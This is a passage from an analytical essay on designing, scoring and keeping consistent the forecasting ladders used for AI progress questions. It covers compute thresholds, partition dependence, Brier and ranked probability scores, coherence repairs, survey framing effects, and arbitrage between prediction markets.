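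Qualitative thresholds can also be too close together. For each of five kinds of task, Cotra chose an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. For video, the easier task was to make a somewhat coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt, and the harder one was to make a film of over ten minutes that she would struggle to tell from typical festival entries. When she reviewed the list in August, she wrote that these two thresholds were too close together, because she suspected that most of the difficulty of the long film was in making a coherent four-minute scene.

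Her two probabilities implied a 60% chance that AI would end the year between the two thresholds. If the thresholds are close in difficulty, that is far too high, and at least one of the probabilities was wrong from the start. The two logistics thresholds look better spaced. In August she couldn't say whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party, but she was confident that none could yet organise a wedding for a hundred guests.

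Even well-placed rungs can go out of date. A normal distribution over doublings, fitted to Cotra's January quantiles, gives about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours by the end of the year, but by early March that was her guess. Rungs at her three quantiles would by then have been settled or nearly settled. For fast-growing metrics, it therefore makes sense to extend the ladder two or three doublings past the top quantile, even though those rungs start with almost no variance, because they are the ones that stay useful after a surprise.

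### Training compute

Two of the most common thresholds for training compute come from laws. One is the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the provider of a general-purpose model must assess risks, test the model for dangerous abilities, secure it and report serious incidents, as Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains. Between about 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, providers mainly have to document their models and respect copyright. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems but left those for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

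The legal status of the 10²⁶ threshold has been less stable. It defined "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, export rules that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. California later used the same number to define the frontier models covered by its 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, so the threshold still matters to developers.

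*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each power of ten in training computation. The paper first projects the total computation used for AI, which grows by a factor of 4.1 a year in its median case. This rate is a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. It then assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

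Kumar and Manning next divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In data for 2017 to 2023, each size class received roughly ten times as much compute in total as the class ten times smaller. About 90% of the year's compute therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They also assume that the largest single run takes between 5% and 50% of the total. They then fill each size class with models until its compute runs out, count the models above each threshold, and repeat the process a thousand times with different random draws.

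The table gives the median count, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The last column is inferred from the percentiles. For example, if the 5th percentile is at least one model, at least one appears in about 95% or more of the simulations.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models by end of 2026 | Models by end of 2028 | Chance of at least one by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) | 95% or more |
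| 10²⁶ | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) | 95% or more |
| 10²⁷ | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) | 95% or more |
| 10²⁸ | 0 (0 to 0) | 3 (0 to 8) | between 50% and 95% |
| 10²⁹ | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) | 5% or less |

This table supports two ladders. One covers the number of models above a threshold. For 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, suitable rungs would be about 100, 165 and 300 models, again spaced at nearly equal ratios. The other covers the compute used in the largest run, where only the 10²⁸ rung is informative at the end of 2028. Powers of ten are too coarse for the second ladder. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, so one power of ten takes about a year and a half. Extra rungs at 3 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁸ would show much more about what forecasters expect.

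Kumar and Manning checked their model by running it for 2020 to 2023, and the 90% intervals contained every observed count. They call this considerable evidence for their forecasts, but it is weaker than that because the data they fitted the model to, from 2017 to 2023, included the test years. Four of the twenty-four checks were also trivial, with no models observed and none predicted. The result for 2024, which they left out of the fit, is better evidence. They predicted 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of that year, and Epoch AI counted 24. However, they had set the size of the largest 2024 model by hand, which helped the prediction somewhat.

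The forecasts also inherit a bias from Epoch's database of notable models, which includes a model only if it is widely cited, expensive, popular, historically important or state of the art. The database covers most models near the frontier but omits many smaller ones, so the counts are more likely to be too low at thresholds far below the frontier. Kumar and Manning describe their medians as lower bounds for this reason.

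### Thresholds that move with the frontier

The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps rising. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number above 10²⁵ FLOP grows by 22 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. A regulator can instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. The median forecast for that definition is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. It barely changes because the threshold rises along with the size of training runs. If every training run were ten times larger, the same number would still be within a factor of ten of the largest.

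To predict how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a forecaster needs a view on how fast compute will grow. Predicting how many will be within a factor of ten of the frontier depends mostly on how many developers can keep up with the leader. The second kind of question also stays informative as the years pass, but it would miss a tenfold increase in the size of every model, which might be what worries a regulator.

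The medians are stable, but the uncertainty around them is large. The 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35 models, since nobody knows how concentrated the industry will be. Moving thresholds are also harder to settle, because if Epoch overestimates the size of the largest run by a factor of two, the threshold for every other model doubles.

### A single rung at 10²⁷

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) collects separate forecasts on whether an American and a non-American developer will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. Both can succeed, so the two probabilities don't need to add up to 100%. A copy of the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* from 17 December 2025 showed a consensus of 81% for an American developer and 55% for a non-American one. The second answer was more informative because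 it had more variance, 0.25 against 0.15.

When the question opened in September 2025, Epoch's largest estimate was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, so the threshold was one doubling away. At a growth factor of four to five a year, a doubling takes five or six months, and the deadline was twenty months away. The same trend would put the largest run at 5 to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Forecasters' 81% therefore implies a fair chance that growth slows or that the outside estimates come out too low. A second rung at 5 × 10²⁷ would have helped separate forecasters who expected the trend to continue from those who expected it to slow.

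Most of the detailed rules cover whose figure for the size of a training run counts. A developer's own statement takes precedence over Epoch's estimate. If the developer publishes nothing, the administrators wait for Epoch, and if Epoch has stopped making estimates, they consult other experts. Epoch labels its estimates from "confident" to "speculative", but even a speculative one can settle the question. The administrators will void the question if a model published before the opening date turns out to have already passed the threshold.

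These rules matter because it can be hard to establish whether a model has passed a compute threshold. In October 2025, traders in Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* put a 57% chance on a public model with 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of that year. Kumar and Manning's April forecast had given it at most 5%. As the year ended, the market's creator said he would start researching whether such a model existed and asked traders for evidence on each side. Relying on official findings is not necessarily safer, since Metaculus annulled a 2024 question on whether the US government would deem a model to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP when forecasters put the chance at 90%.

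One advantage of compute thresholds is that anyone can convert them into hardware. A commenter on Manifold's 2026 list considered a Chinese run of 10²⁷ FLOP lasting six months on Nvidia's H20 chips at 40% utilization. It would need about 1.07 million chips, costing $16 billion before cooling and other equipment. A writer can use similar calculations to check whether anyone could afford to reach a proposed top rung.

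### How the displayed brackets affect the answers

The choice of brackets displayed in a survey can change forecasters' answers, an effect psychologists call *partition dependence*. The discussion so far has assumed that forecasters already hold a distribution and that the ladder only measures it.

In five studies, reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) asked people for the probabilities of the same events or quantities while dividing the possibilities into categories in different ways. The answers leaned towards giving every listed category an equal probability. Fox and Clemen suggested that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, though experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting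 probabilities, showed it too.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter for a ladder. Suppose a respondent gives weight w to the equal share and the rest to their real belief. With N brackets,

stated probability = w/N + (1 − w) × believed probability

Someone might believe there is a 29% chance that METR's best horizon will exceed 32 hours. Let w, the weight their answers give to an even split across the brackets, be a quarter, which is an arbitrary choice. If a survey shows brackets for under 16 hours, 16 to 32, 32 to 64, 64 to 128 and over 128, this person gives the three brackets above 32 hours a total of 37%. If the brackets are instead under 4 hours, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, 16 to 32 and over 32, the same person gives 27% to more than 32 hours. The distortion is proportionally largest in the outermost bracket: if the person believes the chance of exceeding 128 hours is 0.5%, the first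 survey records about 5%.

Betting money doesn't remove the effect. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for it in four kinds of market in *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*. They varied the partition in a two-hour laboratory experiment and in a field experiment, lasting several weeks, on basketball and football World Cup results. In both, prices were biased towards giving each bracket an equal share. Data from betting on horse races and from markets on economic statistics, which resemble Kalshi's ladders, fitted the same pattern. These data are weaker evidence because nobody assigned the brackets at random. Each result alone might have another explanation, but the researchers found none that covered all four.

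This may explain part of the error in Manifold's market for February 2026, where early traders favoured 6 to 8 hours over 8 to 16. Four of the six brackets covered horizons below 8 hours. Nobody ran the same market with different brackets, so there is no way to check.

Asking for quantiles avoids the problem of displayed brackets, because respondents supply the values themselves. Separate yes-or-no rungs don't avoid it completely. A rung has two possible answers, so the equal share is 50%, and with w at a quarter a belief of 6% becomes an answer of 17%. If a survey has to show brackets, its designers can choose them so that an earlier forecast gives each about the same probability. The pull towards equal shares then distorts answers little, at least for respondents who roughly agree with that forecast. With enough respondents, the designers can also show different brackets to randomly chosen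 groups. Comparing the groups measures the effect directly, and averaging them cancels some of it.

### Scoring the answers

The usual score for a single rung is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If f is the forecast probability and o is the result, 1 or 0, the score is

(f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a forecast of 98% scores 0.0004 if the event happens and 0.96 if it doesn't. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) The rule rewards honesty because a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected score by saying p. That expected score is p(1 − p), the variance of the rung's outcome, so even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 on a 50% question.

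The *ranked probability score* of a ladder is the sum of the Brier scores on its rungs. Suppose a forecaster gives exceedance probabilities of 68%, 29% and 6% at 16, 32 and 64 hours. If the horizon turns out to be 20 hours, only the first rung resolves as yes:

(0.68 − 1)² + (0.29 − 0)² + (0.06 − 0)² = 0.102 + 0.084 + 0.004 = 0.19

If it turns out to be 70 hours, all three do:

(0.68 − 1)² + (0.29 − 1)² + (0.06 − 1)² = 0.102 + 0.504 + 0.884 = 1.49

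The ranked probability score depends on how far a forecast missed, while a score that treats the brackets separately doesn't. Suppose two forecasters each gave 10% to more than 64 hours, and the outcome is 70 hours. The first put 60% on 32 to 64 hours, 20% on 16 to 32 and 10% below 16. The second put 10% on 32 to 64 hours, 20% on 16 to 32 and 60% below 16. Adding up squared errors over the four brackets gives both forecasters 1.22, although the first expected a result closer to the outcome. Their ranked probability scores are 0.91 and 1.81.

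Three rungs still miss a good deal. An outcome of 31 hours scores 0.19, the same as 20 hours, and an outcome of 500 hours scores 1.49, the same as 70. Adding more rungs at closer and closer spacing, and multiplying each squared error by the distance between rungs, leads to the *continuous ranked probability score*. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and y the outcome, it is

∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

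where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is a single value, this reduces to the distance between that value and the outcome.

A normal curve through the rungs at 16 and 32 hours, measured in doublings, scores 0.24 for an outcome of 20 hours, 0.33 for 31, 1.15 for 70 and about 3.9 for 500. The score is in the units of the metric, so the choice of scale matters here too. A miss between 64 and 128 hours counts eight times as much as one between 8 and 16 if the scale is hours, and the same if it is doublings.

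Unevenly spaced rungs can distort the simple sum in a similar way. Five of the eighteen rungs on Manifold's horizon ladder lie between 18 and 22 hours. They would make up 28% of the terms in an unweighted score but cover less than a tenth of the ladder's range, measured in doublings. Multiplying each term by the width it represents corrects this.

### Ten rungs are not ten tests

A single number resolves every rung of a ladder. Under the rules of the Manifold ladder, a horizon of 11 hours resolves the rungs at 6, 8 and 10 hours as yes and all the rest as no. Three separate questions could resolve in eight different ways, but rungs at 16, 32 and 64 hours can resolve in only four, because a horizon that passes 64 hours must also pass 16 and 32.

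Treating the rungs as separate tests can make a forecast look much worse than it is. In February 2026, nine of the eighteen rungs on that ladder had prices below 50%, from 45% at 21 hours down to 5% at 50 hours. If METR reported a horizon of 60 hours, all nine would resolve as yes. If the nine questions were independent, the chance of this at those prices would be about one in 2.4 million. But any horizon that passes the top rung also passes the rungs below it, so the chance implied by the ladder is the top rung's price, or one in twenty.

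A ladder's score for a single year also depends heavily on luck. If the probabilities 68%, 29% and 6% are exactly right, the expected ranked probability score is 0.48, but the score in any one year can be as low as 0.19 or as high as 1.49. Even a forecaster who gives exactly the right probabilities will score 1.49 about once in seventeen years. More rungs would measure the distance between the forecast and the outcome more finely, but they wouldn't reduce the role of luck in the outcome. Reading the same ladder repeatedly doesn't add independent results either. Angelini's 282 snapshots of headline inflation ladders cover 46 monthly releases, so they contain at most 46 independent results. Similarly, a yearly AI ladder with eighteen rungs adds only one result per year to a forecaster's record.

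## Keeping answers consistent within one forecaster or one panel

A ladder can take a year to resolve, but anyone can check its answers for consistency on the first day. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that METR's best 50% time horizon will exceed 32 hours and a 50% chance that it will exceed 64 hours. Every horizon above 64 hours is also above 32, so at least one of these answers is wrong, whatever METR measures. Answers are *coherent* if a single probability distribution could have produced them all.

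### The rules

For a ladder with exceedance probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, from the lowest threshold to the highest, the rule is

1 ≥ p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₖ ≥ 0

The probability of exceeding a threshold can't rise as the threshold rises. Equivalently, no bracket can have a negative probability, and the brackets' probabilities must add up to 100%. In the example, the bracket from 32 to 64 hours would have a probability of 40% − 50% = −10%.

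Different question formats allow different mistakes. Forecasters who give a probability for each rung can get the order of the probabilities wrong, but the brackets calculated from them always add up to 100%, because each rung is added once and subtracted once. If forecasters give bracket probabilities directly, the order can't be wrong, but the total might be 90% or 120%. Quantiles have to rise with their percentages, so a 25% quantile of 30 hours is inconsistent with a median of 20 hours.

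Two more rules matter once the questions go beyond a single ladder. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and if one event can't happen without another, it can't be more probable than the other.

A coherent forecast can still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% breaks no rule of probability.

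### Forms that rule out inconsistent answers

The simplest way to prevent inconsistent answers is to collect the whole distribution in one entry, as Metaculus does for numbers and dates. A bracket form can reject any total other than 100%, and a quantile form can reject a value lower than the one before it.

In a 2024 conference poster, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues asked 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. One form showed five brackets whose probabilities had to total 100%. The other asked for the values at the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. Some people typed the five quantiles in reverse order. Others typed numbers that rose and then fell like a bell curve, perhaps because they were entering probabilities instead of exchange rates. Sorting the numbers automatically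 would fix the reversed answers, but the bell-shaped ones would still be meaningless. When the values are out of order, it is better for the form to explain the problem and ask the respondent to try again.

Despite these errors, the quantile form ranked forecasters by skill more reliably. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with brackets. In simulations, the bracket scores bunched together whenever the outcome was unsurprising, which hid differences in skill. These results don't show that quantile forecasts are closer to the truth, because Zhu and colleagues scored the two forms with different rules.

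If a survey has to use separate rungs, it can at least show them all on one page so that respondents can compare their answers. But the displayed thresholds may influence those answers, as displayed brackets do.

### Questions asked one at a time

Language models are convenient for studying what happens without such protection, because a researcher can ask each question in a fresh session with no memory of the others.

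In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built sets of logically linked questions, put each question to a model separately and checked the answers against ten rules of probability. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. A set failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed four of the checks.

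| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no more probable than one it implies | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The third row is the rule for rungs, which o1-mini broke least often of the four. One reason is that it is an inequality, so answers of 70% and 30% can each be ten points off and still be in order, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to exactly 100%. This suggests that reversals will mostly occur between closely spaced rungs, where a small error is enough to cause one.

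More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between average inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of this to stronger models doing better on both measures. The correlation varied a lot by consistency rule, and for the rule about an event and its opposite it was negative on the news questions.

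Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to forecast a stock's return the next day. They used three thresholds to split the range of returns into four brackets, then asked about all fourteen events the brackets can form, including every rung of the ladder. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring brackets but 81.67% to the two together, rather than their sum of 78.33%.

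Their measure is again a guaranteed profit per unit staked. It also equals the largest correction to any answer when the answers are changed as little as possible to make them consistent. Across the fifteen models, the average ranged from 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

Asking GPT-OSS-120B all fourteen questions in one query reduced the inconsistency almost to the level of rounding error. This is the best evidence here for showing a ladder's rungs together, although it comes from one model and one kind of question. Pairing questions with little logical connection made things worse, as did most irrelevant remarks. One of the most harmful remarks was the questioner saying that their gut feeling was around 70%.

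By contrast, most models scored very well when *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checked the consistency of the probabilities they gave to an event's possible outcomes, including chains in which one outcome implies the next. This is compatible with the earlier result if the models saw all of an event's outcomes together, which seems likely. Training may also help. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) found that training models on the outcomes of forecasts reduced their violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, even though the training did not target consistency.

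### Combining a panel's answers

A panel's combined forecast can be incoherent even if each member's forecast is coherent. The table shows three forecasters' coherent views on a time horizon, written as both brackets and rungs.

| | Up to 16 hours | 16 to 32 hours | Above 32 hours | Rung at 16 hours | Rung at 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Eli | 10% | 60% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
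| Fay | 30% | 10% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 33% |

The medians of the brackets add up to only 90%. With other answers, the total can exceed 100%. For example, if the three people give (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), every median is 50% and the total is 150%.

The median forecasts, 70% for the lower rung and 30% for the higher one, are in order, as they always will be if everyone answers every rung coherently. Let m be the median at the lower rung. At least half the panel gave m or less there, and each of those people gave no more at the higher rung. So at least half the panel gave m or less at the higher rung too, and the median there can't be above m. The same argument works for other quantiles.

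Averages give the same forecast in either format. The bracket averages add up to 100%, and subtracting the average rungs also gives 33% for each bracket. With medians, the rungs imply 30%, 40% and 30%, while scaling the bracket medians up to 100% gives a third each. Survey designers who want medians, to limit the influence of extreme answers, should therefore collect rungs or quantiles.

Inconsistency is more likely when different people answer different rungs. Suppose the cautious half of a panel gives 30% at 16 hours and 10% at 32, and the other half gives 80% and 60%. If the cautious half answers only the 16-hour question and the other half answers only the 32-hour one, the panel's figures are 30% and 60%, which is the wrong order. Assigning people to rungs at random makes a reversal much less likely, but a small panel can still produce one by chance.

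Missing answers can distort results even when the probabilities are in the right order. In the poll of METR's staff, twelve answers at 16 hours averaged 68%, and ten answers at 32 hours averaged 29%. Subtracting gives 39% for the bracket from 16 to 32 hours, but the two averages come from different groups. If the ten were all among the twelve, their own average at 16 hours could have been anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on the other two answers. Their bracket would then be between 33% and 53%.

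### Two ways to repair a ladder

Suppose the exceedance probabilities on a four-rung ladder are 70%, 40%, 50% and 10%. The implied bracket probabilities are 30%, 30%, −10%, 40% and 10%. One repair is to set the negative bracket to zero, which raises the total to 110%, and then divide every bracket by 1.1 to restore 100%. The exceedance probabilities become about 73%, 45%, 45% and 9%.

The other repair, *isotonic regression*, works directly on the rungs. It replaces neighbours that are out of order with their average and leaves the rest unchanged, which gives 70%, 45%, 45% and 10%. Averaging can create a new reversal, in which case the process continues. With 45%, 40% and 60%, averaging the last two gives 50%, which is above the 45% before it, so all three become 48.3%.

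The results look similar but guarantee different things. The table shows the total Brier score (lower is better) for each possible outcome.

| Rungs the metric passes | Unrepaired | Truncated and rescaled | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.950 | 0.905 |
| Lowest only | 0.510 | 0.496 | 0.505 |
| Lowest two | 0.710 | 0.587 | 0.605 |
| Lowest three | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.705 |
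| All four | 1.510 | 1.496 | 1.505 |

Truncating and rescaling does better than isotonic regression in four of the five cases. In the fifth, where the metric ends below every threshold, truncating and rescaling does worse than no repair, because the rescaling takes three points from the lowest bracket, where nothing was wrong. Isotonic regression improves the score in every case.

The reason is geometric. Each of the five possible results is a point with four coordinates, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) if the metric passes the lowest two rungs. The forecast is a point too, at (0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and its total Brier score is the squared distance between the two points. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the result points. They form a solid shape without dents, and an incoherent forecast lies outside it. Moving from outside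 such a shape to its nearest point, a step known as *projection*, brings the forecast closer to every point of the shape, including all the possible results. If f is the original forecast, g its projection and v the result,

‖v − g‖² ≤ ‖v − f‖² − ‖g − f‖²

For a ladder, isotonic regression finds this nearest point. Here it moved two rungs by 0.05 each, so the guaranteed gain is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Four of the five rows gain exactly that amount.

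Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the general result for continuous *proper* scoring rules, which reward honesty as the Brier score does. Every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens, and no forecast scores better than a coherent one in every case. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

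The right way to repair inconsistent answers depends on the scoring rule. If two rungs are out of order at 2% and 20%, the nearest coherent answer under the Brier score is 11% for both, the average of the two probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it is about 7% for both, because the log odds are averaged instead.

### What a repair can't fix

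The guarantee covers the total error over all the rungs, not the error on each rung. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection makes both 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first answer, which was exactly right, gets worse, and that hurts anyone who needed only that answer.

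Projection also doesn't account for how much thought went into each answer. If forty people answered the rung given 40% and five answered the rung given 50%, a weighted average of 41% makes more sense, and the guarantee then applies to a score with the same weights. The repaired ladder also has two equal rungs, which imply no chance of a result between them, and probably nobody on the panel believes that. Asking the respondents again, if that is still possible, is better than any formula.

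Making answers consistent usually improves accuracy only slightly. Yuan and colleagues tested several methods on forecasts by a GPT-5.1 system with web search, using questions from ForecastBench. For each question they generated related ones, such as its opposite and a chain of weaker and stronger versions, and then reconciled the answers. Projection removed every inconsistency and lowered the Brier score by 2.8%. A small language model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast lowered it by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure. Without the reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. A language model without that training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate.

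The theorem didn't guarantee even the 2.8%, because it covers the total over the original and generated questions, and Yuan and colleagues scored only the original ones. In earlier experiments, Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's answers by arbitraging them against its answers to related questions. This made the model more consistent on the rules they corrected for, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

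### Two wordings, two timelines

The best-known inconsistencies in AI forecasting come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

Half the respondents in a survey by Grace and colleagues gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Both question forms measure the same distribution, but the results were very different. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years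 away in the second.

No respondent answered both forms of the question, so none contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned at random, so the two halves are unlikely to have held such different views, and the form of the question must account for most of the gap. Few people already have a full probability distribution in mind, and the form probably influences the one they construct. Part of the gap may also come from the fitted curves, since one half named the 50% date directly and the other half usually didn't. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Their combined date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

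The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. The survey also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, and the 10% dates were 2027 and 2037. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations can't be later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found the same pattern in the 2016 survey, with occupations reaching 50% only after 122 years.

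Grace and colleagues say that they don't know the cause, but they offer several explanations that would make the answers less unreasonable:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The question about occupations came after others on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. Thinking through hard cases may have pushed the date back.
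- Respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations".
- They may have forecast when companies would *adopt* the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

Disruption to science alone can't easily explain the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that machines will do every task by 2037 if science continues undisturbed. That is about halfway between the survey's 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2047. If doing every task implies doing every occupation, this person can consistently give the survey's 10% for every occupation by 2037 only if they think science has at most a one-in-three chance of continuing undisturbed.

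The adoption explanation is more plausible, because even careful readers make that mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models did the primary drafting of the report, and human researchers checked and revised it.) Elsewhere, though, the report treats the 69-year gap as a framing effect.

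If the hard cases moved the date, the answers about occupations may be more considered, since "every task" also includes the hardest task of the hardest job. If respondents misread the occupations question, 2116 is a forecast of something else. Projecting the two answers onto a common date would hide this uncertainty without resolving it. It makes more sense to report both dates with their wordings, and to ask some future respondents both questions side by side.

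### A forecast vote share is not a probability

Some errors pass every coherence check. The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey of its expert panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert forecast that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance of that scenario.

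Shares of three options add up to 100% just as probabilities do, so nothing in the numbers gave the mistake away. The two quantities can still be far apart. An expert who wants the smallest expected squared error should give the average share over all the possible futures. Suppose one expert thinks that rapid progress has a 10% chance, that 80% of the panel would recognise it, and that 17% would choose "rapid" even if progress were slower:

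0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 23%

Another might think that rapid progress has a 40% chance, but that only half the panel would choose "rapid" if it came and 5% if it didn't:

0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 5% = 23%

Both experts give the same answer, although one considers rapid progress four times as likely as the other. Critics also argued that many respondents had probably not noticed the difference and had entered their own probabilities, and at least one panelist said he had done so. If that was common, the answers mix the two quantities, and no calculation can separate them.

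The institute chose the unusual wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A panel vote will settle the question and let the institute score the forecasts. The institute also pointed out that this was one question among many and that its other findings didn't depend on it.

The institute did accept the correction. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, both the report and the announcement now give the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also agreed to add that "rapid" means the best match of the three scenarios, which matters because the survey had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario.

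The new wording makes the statement accurate, but it can't recover the probability that most readers wanted. To get that, the survey could have asked for the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, which the institute could still score in 2030. An expert who distrusts the panel would still have to allow for its mistakes, so it would also help to ask experts directly for their own views, although nobody could score the answers.

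## Keeping prices consistent across linked prediction markets

A survey organiser can correct a panel's inconsistent answers with a formula, but prices on an exchange become consistent only if traders can profit from correcting them or the exchange's software links them. Consistency is hard to achieve for AI ladders because they often take a year to settle and attract few traders.

### One arbitrage, step by step

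Suppose an exchange lists two contracts on METR's best 50% time horizon a year from now. "Above 16 hours" trades at 60 cents and "above 32 hours" at 65 cents, even though a horizon above 32 hours can't be more likely than one above 16.

A trader can profit from this without any view on AI. She buys YES on the lower rung for 60 cents and NO on the higher rung for 35 cents, which is a dollar minus the 65-cent price of YES. The pair costs 95 cents and pays as follows.

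| Best horizon | YES on "above 16 hours" | NO on "above 32 hours" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours or less | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Over 16, up to 32 hours | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Above 32 hours | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The trader gets at least a dollar whatever METR measures, so she gains at least 5 cents. Her purchases also push the lower rung's price up and the higher rung's price down. If enough traders do the same, the prices return to the right order.

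But she won't receive the dollar for a year. If she could earn 5% elsewhere, her 95 cents would have earned 4.75 cents, so the trade leaves her a quarter of a cent better off per pair. On a thousand pairs, she ties up $950 for a year to earn $2.50 more than she would have elsewhere. A fee of an eighth of a cent per contract would eliminate that gain, and a fee of one cent per contract would turn it into a loss of about 1.9 cents per pair.

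The smallest inversion worth trading depends on the fees for the pair (f), the interest rate (r) and the number of years until settlement (t):

d = 1 + f − 1/(1 + r)ᵗ

| Time to settlement | Smallest profitable inversion, no fees | With one cent per contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 cents | 2.4 cents |
| 3 months | 1.2 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 2 years | 9.3 cents | 11.3 cents |

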